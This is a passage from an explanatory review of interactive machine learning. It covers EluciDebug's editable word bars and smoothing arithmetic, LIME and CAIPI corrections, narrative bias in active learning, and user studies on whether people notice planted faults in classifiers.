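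### An explanation that is also the control

In the "Important words" panel, each word has a blue bar for hockey and a green one for baseball. The height of a bar shows how likely the word is in that topic. Users can drag the bars and add or remove words, and the classifier changes accordingly, so they correct it in the same place they read its explanation. The word cloud is not editable. It contains only the words in the selected message, so it could not replace the full list, but the researchers left open whether making it editable too would help.

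An undo button reverses any number of changes to the panel. AutoCoder's users had often made their classifiers worse, and Kulesza and colleagues wanted people to experiment without worrying about doing harm.

EluciDebug shows the effects of each change by putting a green arrow beside any number that has just gone up and a red one beside any that has gone down. Hovering over an arrow brings up a note such as "Confidence increased by 9%". Messages whose predicted topic has just changed get a grey background. Users can therefore see that a correction had an effect even if it didn't change any message's predicted topic.

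The remaining principle, to always honour feedback, is easy to follow for labels because each newly labelled message joins the training data and counts as much as any other. Word corrections are harder to honour over time because of the classifier's mathematics.

### What went wrong with a learning thermostat

Kulesza and colleagues based this principle on a study of the Nest, a thermostat that builds a heating and cooling schedule from its owner's adjustments. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, ten of which also kept diaries for three weeks. According to the 2015 paper, the study showed that people stop giving feedback when the system seems to ignore it.

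Some of the interviews fit that reading. One participant called the thermostat "arrogant" and wanted an evening setting of 75 degrees to stay at 75 for the night. Another could not tell what the Nest was learning and decided it was easier to enter a schedule by hand. A third deleted some temporary settings from the schedule, found that the Nest no longer learned from new adjustments, and assumed this was "probably my fault".

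But other owners had trouble because the Nest followed their adjustments too closely. One family turned the temperature down for a pregnant daughter who was visiting, and the Nest treated this as a daily habit. Several people complained that it merely memorised whatever they did. These owners' adjustments changed the schedule, but the Nest had no information about why they had made them. Alice has the same problem when she drags Bob's message to the sports folder.

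Yang and Newman proposed letting people flag an adjustment as an exception, so that the system would not learn from it. Their study is therefore at least as much evidence for letting users explain a correction as for honouring every correction. Its evidence on whether people give up is mixed. Many who disliked the learned schedule edited it by hand but left the learning feature on. They may have been unusually patient, since most participants were technically skilled and interested in new gadgets.

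### What happens when a user drags a bar

EluciDebug estimates the probability of a word *w* in a folder *c* as

Pr(*w* | *c*) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

Here *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term *p* is a small constant, usually 1, added to every count. The sums in the denominator run over all the words the classifier uses. In effect, the smoothing term adds imaginary occurrences of a word, and EluciDebug lets the user decide how many.

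Suppose the classifier uses ten words, each folder contains 100 occurrences of them in total, and every smoothing term is 1. "Canadian" occurs three times in hockey mail and once in baseball mail. Its probability is 4/110 (3.6%) in hockey mail and 2/110 (1.8%) in baseball mail, so the ratio is 2.

Alice thinks the word is stronger evidence than that, and drags the hockey bar up to 12.4%. The program raises the word's smoothing term for hockey from 1 to 12 to match the new height. The numerator is now 12 + 3 = 15, and the denominator is 121 because the smoothing terms for hockey add up to 21 instead of 10. A black line on the bar still marks the classifier's own estimate.

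| Situation | Hockey | Baseball | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 4/110 | 2/110 | 2.0 |
| Hockey term raised to 12 | 15/121 | 2/110 | 6.8 |
| Ten times the data, same terms | 42/1,021 | 11/1,010 | 3.8 |
| Ten times the data, rescaled terms | 150/1,210 | 20/1,100 | 6.8 |

In the earlier example, a quarter of the mail was about hockey, and a message containing only "canadian" had a 40% chance of being about hockey. The new ratio of 6.8 raises that chance to 69%, so the classifier puts the message in the hockey folder.

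The correction also affects words that Alice did not touch. Because the hockey denominator grew from 110 to 121, each of the other nine words is about 9% less likely in hockey mail. A message that contains "canadian" once and the other words 13 times in total would become very slightly less likely to go to hockey, even though Alice raised a hockey word. The effect is large here because the invented folders are small. With more data, adjusting one bar would change the denominator much less.

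Word corrections are hard to honour because they have less effect as the user labels more messages, as the third row of the table shows. If Alice keeps labelling until each folder has ten times as many occurrences of every word, her 12 imaginary occurrences are added to 30 real ones, and the ratio falls to 3.8. Without any correction it would have been 2.8, so a change that once more than tripled the ratio now raises it by only about a third.

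EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating the smoothing terms whenever new labels change the counts. It keeps each word's term proportional to that word's count, and the sum of the terms proportional to the total count. In the example, every term becomes ten times larger, which restores the ratio of 6.8.

Statisticians usually want a prior belief to have less influence as evidence accumulates, so that the evidence can outweigh a mistaken belief. EluciDebug weakens this protection so that users' corrections last, which is worthwhile only if the corrections are sound.

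### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

To test EluciDebug, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with no more than introductory programming experience. Forty used the full prototype, and the other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, in which they could only label messages. A tutorial taught both groups how to use the program but not how it made predictions, and everyone practised for three minutes on messages about outer space and medicine.

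The main task began with five hockey messages and five baseball messages already in their folders, and another 1,185 without labels. Participants had 30 minutes to "make the computer's predictions as accurate as possible".

People with the full version added an average of 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted the importance of words 18.3 times. They labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 in the labelling group. Three of them labelled none, while the least active person in the labelling group labelled 56. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that having word tools on the screen discouraged people from labelling.

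Users rated the full version more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 compared with 4.3, and the researchers found no sign that it took more effort to use. One of its users "felt in control of all the settings". Several people in the labelling group asked for information about how the program sorted messages, and one called the session "a long 30 minutes".

### What the 52% gain in understanding measured

The paper's summary reports that explanatory debugging increased understanding by 52%. The figure comes from a written test about two new topics, swimming and tennis. Participants received three short messages and were told that the software had been trained only on these. They then had to predict where it would file 12 new messages and explain why.

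The researchers wrote each new message so that a single factor decided the answer. The factor was an obvious word, the sizes of the folders, or a "subtle" word, which has no ordinary connection with a topic but happened to appear in that topic's training messages.

| Questions about | Maximum | Full version | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Subtle words | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
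| Folder sizes | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

These are the published averages, although the labelling group's add up to slightly less than its total. The totals differ by 5.4 points, 4 of which come from the questions about subtle words. Those were the only one of the three kinds of question on which the groups differed significantly.

During the test, the people who had used the full version also had a sheet like the "Important words" panel, while the labelling group had only the three training messages. People with the sheet could look up whether a strange word counted towards swimming, although they still had to trust it over common sense. The labelling group could have found the same words in the training messages, but nothing had taught them that such words mattered.

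The result is good evidence that people can use this kind of explanation while they can see it, which is when they would normally need it. It is weaker evidence that they had formed a better mental model that they could use without the sheet.

The questions about folder sizes come closer to testing that, because a chart of words does not show folder sizes. Most people in both groups did not give a correct reason for any of these questions, and the difference between 1.8 and 0.6 was not statistically significant. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that users either did not understand the graph of folder sizes or did not notice it. Users may also have had little reason to look at it, because the folders started out equal in size and users could drag the bars for words but not the bars for folder sizes.

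The paper also reports that people with higher test scores tended to have more accurate classifiers (ρ = .28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But this calculation pooled all 77 participants, and those with the full version averaged higher on both measures. That gap between the groups could produce a correlation by itself, even if understanding had no effect on accuracy within either group.

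### Ten words or every word

The researchers calculated two F1 scores for each person. The first was for the classifier the person had worked with. The second was for a new classifier, which they trained afterwards on every word in the messages the person had labelled.

| Words used by the classifier | Full version | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| The selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

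All the differences between the groups were significant. On the classifiers that people actually used, those with the full version did better with fewer actions. Each action raised F1 by an average of 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.16 in the labelling group, which is the basis for the paper's claim that users could correct mistakes "up to twice as efficiently". But people with the full version made about 108 changes in half an hour, or one every 17 seconds, while the labelling group labelled a message every 10 seconds. The full version's advantage was therefore much smaller per minute than per action.

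Besides the way people corrected them, the two groups' classifiers differed in how many words they used and how those words were chosen. In the labelling group, the program always used ten words and chose them again after each label. People with the full version started with ten but added far more than they removed, finishing with an average of about 36. The team's tests had found no benefit from increasing the number of automatically chosen words from 10 to 50, so the extra words alone may not explain the difference in results. But the labelling group could get a useful word onto the list only by labelling messages that contained it.

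When the classifiers could use every word, the labelling group scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87, because the labelling group had supplied almost four times as many labels. The 0.87 came from the EluciDebug group's labels alone, whereas their labels and all their word corrections together had reached 0.85. An ordinary classifier using every word would therefore have done about as well for them without their work on the bars.

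Word editing may still have helped users of the full version choose which messages to label. After the same number of actions, the labelling group's classifiers never beat the other group's, even with every word included. Kulesza and colleagues took this as a sign that each label from users of the full version was usually more useful.

The comparison shows that a classifier small enough to explain fully can perform worse than a larger one. With 1,185 messages available and ten seconds enough to label each, people would have got the best results from a classifier too large for them to inspect. Alice, however, has only a few messages from Bob. Word corrections don't need any examples, so she could also use them to set up a new folder before any mail has arrived for it. Where labelling is quick, Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining word corrections with labels and reminding users that labels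 are useful.

### Removing words that look wrong

Users of the full version removed an average of 7.4 of the ten words that EluciDebug chose. EluciDebug had only ten training messages, so many of those words were probably there by chance, and removing them may have been sensible. In a larger collection, a word that seems irrelevant can be real evidence, as "writes" was for the medicine posts in the AutoCoder team's follow-up study.

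People find such words hard to recognise. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested people on words that were good clues to whether a text was positive or negative but did not look like good clues. Without extra help, people judged a word's direction correctly half the time, no better than guessing. Only a quarter of their answers were right about both the direction and whether the classifier should use the word as strong evidence. They did significantly better when they could see how the texts containing the word divided between positive and negative. A word editor could show the same information before a user deletes a word.

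Users can also make the opposite mistake and strengthen a word only because the program already favours it. EluciDebug's bars start at the classifier's own estimate. If Alice sees that "canadian" has a taller bar for hockey, agrees and drags it higher, the classifier treats her correction as new knowledge. But she may have got the idea from the chart, which reflects just four occurrences of the word. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) warns that a system can count its training data twice in this way and fit that data too closely. It proposes estimating how much of a user's feedback comes from what the system has just displayed, and learning only from the rest.

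Even well-meant edits may not help on average. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) combined experiments and simulations in which people chose the words a classifier used to tell positive texts from negative ones. Overall, the changes did not improve the classifier, and they could make it worse on new texts. The researchers warned against quick edits that respond to one local problem without considering the whole model.

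This seems to conflict with the gains in the EluciDebug experiment, but the amount of training data may explain some of the difference. When a classifier has been trained on only ten messages, a user can improve it a lot with basic knowledge, such as that the word "goalie" suggests hockey. When it already has plenty of examples, the user's knowledge adds less and a bad edit can do more harm.

### Was it the explanation or the editing?

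EluciDebug's full version had both explanations and word editing, and the labelling version had neither, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the difference. Kulesza and colleagues expected the two to work best together. They predicted that explanations would frustrate people who had no way to correct the faults they saw.

In 2020, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this prediction in *No Explainability without Accountability*, using a similar naive Bayes classifier and the same two sports. They recruited 180 people online, and each reviewed 20 emails that the classifier had sorted. Half saw an explanation that highlighted the three most influential words in each email. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third could correct or confirm the topic, and a third could name three words that the classifier should use.

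With a classifier that was 76.5% accurate, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while both kinds of feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. As predicted, people who got explanations but could not respond were therefore among the least satisfied. However, explanations did not increase their frustration significantly more than that of people who could give feedback. Many participants complained about the highlighted words, which suggests that they were mainly annoyed at seeing how poor the classifier was, rather than at being unable to respond. In a second experiment with a classifier that was 94.4% accurate, explanations no longer increased frustration.

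Smith-Renner and colleagues then applied the feedback from the first experiment to the classifier. Labels raised its accuracy from 76.5% to an average of 83.6%, and words raised it to 86.2%. People who named words had supplied more information for each email, giving three words and a topic instead of a topic alone. Seeing an explanation changed the improvement by less than 0.2 percentage points.

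In this experiment, people gave equally useful corrections with and without explanations. But the classifier did not change while they worked, so they could not see the effect of a correction and respond to it. EluciDebug's users could see every word and watch the predictions change after each edit, which gave them more opportunity to use the explanation as a guide. It would be hard to test EluciDebug's explanations separately from its correction method, because users correct the classifier by dragging the same bars that show how it works.

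## CAIPI: correcting models too complex to show in full

EluciDebug could show its users everything behind a prediction because its classifier used only a few dozen words, each with its own bars. But a neural network that recognises animals in photographs combines the colour values of individual pixels through many layers of calculation, so no single weight stands for "snow" or "pointed ears". Even a user who could see all the weights would not know which one to change.

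Researchers who wanted to correct such models therefore fitted a second, much simpler model that approximates the network only for items similar to the one in question, and showed users that model instead. Such an explanation is unsound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, but it can still be useful if the simpler model approximates the network closely enough around that one prediction.

### How LIME explains one prediction

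Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs only the classifier's answers, so it works with any classifier:

1. Divide the item into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many copies of the item, each with some parts removed at random.
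3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its predictions.
4. Fit a formula that adds up a weight for each part present. Copies that resemble the original count for more, and only a few parts may have a weight.
5. Show the user those parts and their weights.

In the fourth step, LIME looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

sum over the copies of closeness × (classifier's probability − formula's result)²

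Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup post a 0.9 probability of being about atheism. Removing the word "god" lowers the probability to 0.8, removing "posting" lowers it to 0.3, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. The formula 0.2 + 0.6 × posting + 0.1 × god, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, fits all four results. From it, the user can see that the prediction depends mostly on "posting", a word that has nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real classifier with this fault. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same collection, but "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

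The formula can also mislead. Suppose another classifier gives 0.9 only when both words are present and 0.2 otherwise. If all four versions count equally, the best formula gives each word a weight of 0.35. A user would wrongly conclude that either word raises the probability by itself. Some reasons cannot appear in the explanation. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which no patch of pixels can represent.

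Even so, people can use these explanations to improve a text classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to read LIME's explanations of the atheism classifier and mark words it should not use. After three rounds of about four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better than the original's 57.3% accuracy on religious and atheist websites that the workers had never seen. But this kind of correction needs a classifier whose features are words that people can delete, and a network that works on pixels has no "snow" feature to remove.

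### From interface research to machine learning

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a way around this. They called their general approach explanatory interactive learning, in which a program explains its predictions while it learns and the user can correct the explanations as well as the labels. They cited EluciDebug and the earlier email studies by Stumpf and colleagues, and noted that this work had concentrated on simple models such as naive Bayes. They also drew on machine learning research into feature feedback, an idea that *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) traces to 1990. They named their system CAIPI after the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes.

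The exchange between user and system changed when machine learning researchers took it up. CAIPI uses active learning, so the program picks the items the user reviews, whereas EluciDebug's users picked their own. CAIPI's users can also only mark parts of an item that should not matter, and can't add a word or give one more weight. Alice could tell CAIPI to ignore Bob's address, for example, but not to start using the word "hockey".

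### One correction, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. A user might want to repair such a classifier with CAIPI.

CAIPI first picks an unlabelled photograph for which the classifier's prediction is uncertain, such as one with a 55% probability of showing a wolf. It displays the photograph, the prediction "wolf" and LIME's explanation, which highlights the snow. If the prediction and explanation were both right, the user would have nothing to correct. If the prediction were wrong, she would supply only the right label. Here the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, which Teso and Kersting call "right for the wrong reasons", so she confirms the label and marks the snow as irrelevant.

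CAIPI then makes several copies of the photograph, replaces the snow in each with something else, such as random pixels, and keeps the label "wolf". It adds the original and the copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

With five copies, the training set grows from 20 photographs to 26. The rule "snow means wolf" was right for all 20 but is right for only 21 of the 26, because the five new wolves have no snow. A rule based on the animal's face would be right for all 26, so training now favours the face over the snow.

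The replacement has to be chosen with care. Teso and Kersting also let CAIPI take it from other training examples with the same label, but if every wolf in the collection stands in snow, the replacement would be snow too.

The copies can make a simple classifier ignore the snow. Suppose it computes a score as *a* × face + *b* × snow, and two copies have the same value for the face but values of 1 and 5 for the snow. If training gives both copies the same score, then *b* = 5*b*, so *b* must be zero. In a support vector machine, this holds for copies that lie exactly on the margin, the boundary zone that determines the classifier. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, where the copies are just more training data and enough photographs of wolves in snow could outweigh them. EluciDebug, by contrast, rescaled its users' corrections so that new labels would not weaken them.

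### How well the corrections worked

One of Teso and Kersting's experiments used 5 × 5 grids of coloured squares and two rules for classifying them. Under the first, a grid is positive if its four corners have the same colour. Under the second, it is positive if the three middle squares in the top row all have different colours. Every grid in the collection satisfied both rules or neither, so no number of labels could show which rule the user had in mind.

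When the researchers simulated a user who marked squares as irrelevant to one rule, a support vector machine designed to rely on few features moved towards that rule. A standard support vector machine hardly changed, because it could keep using both rules at once. So even when the user is right, whether a correction works depends partly on the learning algorithm.

The largest gain was on a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The researchers added a 4 × 4 patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the category in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained without corrections learned to use the patches and was only 48% accurate on the test pictures. With one altered copy of each training picture, accuracy rose to 82%. With more copies, it exceeded the 85% achieved by a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez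 published in 2017, which penalises a network during training for being sensitive to the marked pixels.

This experiment tested the altered copies but not the exchange with a user. The program corrected every training picture using the exact location of the patch. At ten seconds per picture, a person would need about 28 hours to mark 10,000. The simulated users in the other experiments also made no mistakes and marked every irrelevant part the explanation showed.

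Teso and Kersting also ran the full loop on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. Corrections brought LIME's explanations closer to a list of relevant words. An algorithm chose that list, so the result does not show that people would find the explanations more sensible.

The only people in the study were 17 students, who watched a program learn to classify tiny black-and-white images but did not correct it. They saw the same predictions three times. Six students thought the program had learned the right rule when there were no explanations, 11 when the explanations came to match the rule, and two when the explanations never matched it. The explanations affected what the students believed, but the experiment did not test whether they would have made useful corrections.

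### When the program chooses what to show

CAIPI's user sees only the items that the program selects, and the program can't deliberately select mistakes that it has no sign of. Teso, one of CAIPI's developers, argued with Popordanoska and Kumar in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) that this can make a model look better than it is. They called the problem narrative bias.

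In one example, a map has 941 blue points and 100 red ones. The red points lie in 25 small clusters on a regular grid, with blue points everywhere else. A classifier starts with five labelled points, which cover a few red clusters at most. It is least certain at the edges of those clusters, so it selects points there for the user to label and soon predicts them correctly, with sensible explanations. But it labels the undiscovered red clusters blue with high confidence, so it never selects points from them. These are surprise failures, which the lowest-confidence method in WYSIWYT/ML also missed. CAIPI's user, however, has an extra reason to trust the classifier, because they have just seen a series of good explanations.

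Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso's *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020) measured the bias as the classifier's F1 score on the items shown to the user minus its F1 score on separate test data. A positive result means that the items shown make the classifier look better than it is. On the map, active learning based on uncertainty had an average F1 of 0.52 and a bias of 0.34, so the classifier would have seemed to the user to score about 0.86.

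The problem is less common than this example might suggest. The same paper reports results for 15 standard data sets. On 12 of them the bias was negative, meaning the selected items made the classifier look worse than it was, because uncertain items are usually hard. The bias became positive on all 15 only after the researchers reversed the labels in 10 of 100 clusters to create hidden pockets of errors. The objection therefore matters most where a model has large blind spots, for instance because one category is rare or the data have changed since training. A user can't easily tell from CAIPI's selections whether a model has such blind spots.

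### Letting the user look for the mistakes

As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues proposed explanatory guided learning, which lets the user choose the items again. The program fits a simple model that imitates the classifier everywhere, not just around one prediction, and presents it as a summary. The user looks for a part of the summary that seems wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it. The program adds the example to the training data, retrains the classifier and updates the summary.

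The first prototype summarised the classifier as ten clusters, each with a typical example. The second used rules, usually 5 to 30 of them. One rule, from a data set about hepatitis patients, predicted death for anyone aged 39 to 48 with an alkaline phosphatase level (a blood test result) above 73. A doctor could judge such a rule quickly and, if it was wrong, supply an example of a patient who fit it but survived.

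On the map of red and blue points, this method reached an average F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.52 for active learning. On the 15 standard data sets, it did better than active learning on seven, worse on seven and equally well on one. So its main benefit is finding blind spots, and where there are few of them, it is no better on average than active learning at choosing examples.

These results also came from simulated users, who had the correct labels and usually went straight to the part of the summary with the most mistakes. The researchers simulated less attentive users by making the choice partly random. The chance of choosing a cluster with *m* mistakes was proportional to exp(θ*m*), where a lower θ means less attention. With θ = 0.1, a user choosing between clusters with 20 and 10 mistakes would pick the worse one 73% of the time. The method still worked well on the map with this level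 of attention. But real users have to read the summary and find the mistakes themselves, and Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more effort than checking one prediction.

A summary of a whole neural network is also more complete than a LIME explanation but probably less accurate about any particular prediction. In addition, the user corrects the classifier with labelled examples, which are as ambiguous as Alice's dragging. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two methods, for example by occasionally showing the summary during a session with a system like CAIPI.

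### Correcting explanations or correcting behaviour

Since 2018, researchers have developed many alternatives to CAIPI's altered copies. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), the expanded version of Teso and Kersting's work, turns users' marks into a penalty during training, so the program has no copies to store. Teso and colleagues' 2022 overview reports that a comparison of such methods found none that was best on every test.

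Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared CAIPI, a penalty method and a combination of the two in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*. They used 1,830 photographs, each showing one person labelled male or female, and tried to make a neural network use the person rather than the background. They used outlines of the people in place of users' corrections. They then measured how much the outline overlapped with the area an explanation highlighted, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

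| Method | Photographs corrected | Copies of each | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | None | None | 0.32 | 74.6% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 1 | 0.34 | 75.4% |
| CAIPI | Uncertain | 5 | 0.23 | 71.2% |
| CAIPI | Confident and correct | 1 | 0.38 | 72.9% |
| CAIPI | Confident and correct | 5 | 0.50 | 66.1% |
| Combination | Confident and correct | 1 | 0.49 | 73.3% |

The version of CAIPI with the best overlap was also 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the uncorrected network. Only two of the 22 set-ups the researchers tried were more accurate than the uncorrected network, both by less than one point. Some loss of accuracy might be acceptable if the uncorrected network had wrongly relied on the background, but a test on photographs from the same collection cannot show whether the corrected network would do better on photographs from other collections.

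Corrections usually worked better on photographs that the network had classified confidently and correctly than on uncertain ones. CAIPI was originally designed to select uncertain examples, but this result fits its purpose, because users are most likely to find that a network is right for the wrong reasons when its prediction is confident and correct.

Satriani and colleagues also report that the errors became more evenly divided between men and women. With the best-overlap version of CAIPI, women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52%. But the network made more errors on both groups, misclassifying about 18 women per 100 photographs instead of 14, and about 16 men instead of 12.

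Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that an explanation may look better even when the model has not changed much. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading clues, such as a coloured patch or a tint over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images where the clues no longer matched the clothing. Training on copies that showed only the clothing, a method closely related to CAIPI's, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Methods that trained the explanation itself to highlight the clothing raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points.

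In one case, a combination of these methods made a network rely less on the patch and shifted its explanations to the clothing. But the explanations changed more than the network's behaviour did, so they described the network less accurately than before. A user who looked only at the explanations would have overestimated the repair. This also weakens Teso and Kersting's newsgroup result, because they judged those corrections by the explanations. A safer check is to change the suspicious part of an image and see whether the prediction changes.

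Altered copies worked best against patches and backgrounds, which the researchers could remove without changing the clothing, and less well against a tint that covered everything.

### Who supplies the corrections

Some recent methods require less work from the user. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), the program generates an altered image, and the user only has to compare it with the original and accept or discard it as a training example. Most of the experiments used a neural network in place of the person.

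*FLEx* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models without retraining them. It groups a model's errors and selects typical ones, and people write explanations of them. It tests each explanation by rerunning the model until the explanation corrects the answer, then adds a summary of the explanations to the model's later prompts. Users can therefore tell the model what to do as well as what to ignore.

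Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, had real people check and correct explanations, a step that most of these experiments simulate. Their 713 participants saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked the area a classifier had used to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. On average, their boxes covered 76% of the face in the first study (88% for easy photographs and 62% for hard ones) and 78% in the second. Whether the classifier's mistakes came early or late made little difference.

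So people can give reasonably good corrections quickly when they know what a correct explanation looks like. But the classifier was fictitious, so the study could not show whether the corrections would have improved a model. The participants also knew the box belonged on the face, whereas someone who sees snow highlighted behind a wolf has to work out that the snow should not matter.

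## Experiments on whether people notice a faulty model

Every method that lets people correct a model through its explanations assumes that they will notice something is wrong when they see an explanation of a faulty model. CAIPI's user, for example, must notice that the model is relying on the snow behind the wolf. Researchers can test this assumption by planting a known fault in a model and asking people to judge the model.

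### Four faults in a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breed predicted for each, and a feature attribution shown as a heatmap. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

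Some testers saw a sound classifier. The others saw one of four faults:

- *Spurious background:* the classifier had learned to rely on the background of a photograph.
- *Wrong labels:* some of the training photographs had the wrong label.
- *Lost weights:* the top layer of the network had gone back to its untrained state, as can happen through a coding error.
- *Unfamiliar inputs:* the dogs belonged to breeds that the classifier had never learned.

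Testers rejected the classifiers with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar inputs, mainly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely gave the heatmaps as their reason.

Testers were less sure about the classifier that relied on a spurious background. Their median ratings of it were 2, 2 and 3 with the three kinds of heatmap, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound classifier. With each kind, most testers said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the classifier, and some still recommended it. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how much the heatmaps contributed to the lower ratings. Adebayo and colleagues also note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

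Some heatmaps showed so little sign of a fault that looking more carefully would not reveal it. In separate tests without participants, the heatmap for a mislabelled training image looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one. Some methods produced almost the same heatmap even after the researchers had reset the network's upper layers.

### Confirming a suspected fault and discovering a new one

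*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the model relies on a hospital tag in some of the images.

If a colleague has warned her about tags, she can test that suspicion by picking X-rays that have a tag, asking for the heatmap behind the prediction "arthritis" and checking whether the tag lights up. Without the warning, she discovers the fault only if she happens to open an X-ray with a tag, sees that the heatmap highlights it and realises that the model should not be using it. If 5% of the X-rays have a tag and she inspects ten at random, there is a 60% chance that she sees no tags and so cannot discover the fault from the heatmaps.

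To test the difference, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, concept scores, or predictions alone. A concept score estimates how much a category depends on a feature that someone has named in advance, such as a striped pattern.

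| What people saw | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These are median ratings. People who had no warning did not clearly reject the faulty model with any kind of explanation, although heatmaps and concept scores made them more hesitant about it. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it. People who were warned but saw only predictions still gave it a 4. The warning also lowered the rating of the sound model among people who saw concept scores or only predictions.

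Concept scores may have worked best because they let people check a named feature directly. But someone has to think of the feature first, so the method is much better suited to confirming a fault than to discovering one.

### True information that hides a fault

Newer experiments have planted faults outside image recognition. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and everyone else will pass. The model is 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate.

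Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

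In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. People with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with about 70% in the other groups, and they trusted it more than people with the least information did. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified what the predictions depended on, and nobody identified it fully.

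Correll and colleagues deliberately chose unhelpful extra information and left out measures that would have exposed the rule. Their study shows a risk in making explanations more complete by adding whatever facts are available, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen explanation would have failed. The listeners in the 2013 music study learned more from fuller explanations, but those described how the recommender worked, whereas the bar exam charts mostly described the training data.

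### Seeing a fault and not minding

In Müller and Klausing's *When more precision is worse* (2026), the explanation did show the fault. A simulated AI system judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each judgement, the screen showed five other photographs that the system supposedly treated as similar. If all five shared the original's background, the background had influenced the judgement. A training video had warned the 59 participants that photographs can be too similar, and that a system may then fail on new images.

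Participants rated how well the system had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forty people showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and only five preferred a varied one. In some cases, people rated the system higher for repeating the background, which was irrelevant, even though the photographs differed in the most relevant feature, how close the person was to the tracks.

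Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one intended. They may have asked themselves whether the background matters for danger, rather than whether the system used it. Having decided that it doesn't matter, they would have ignored it. The wording of the rating is also ambiguous, because someone could notice the repeated background and still think the system had done its job. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, people did detect such faults, but the explanation usually isolated one obvious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. In this experiment, people had to notice a pattern across several photographs.

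### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

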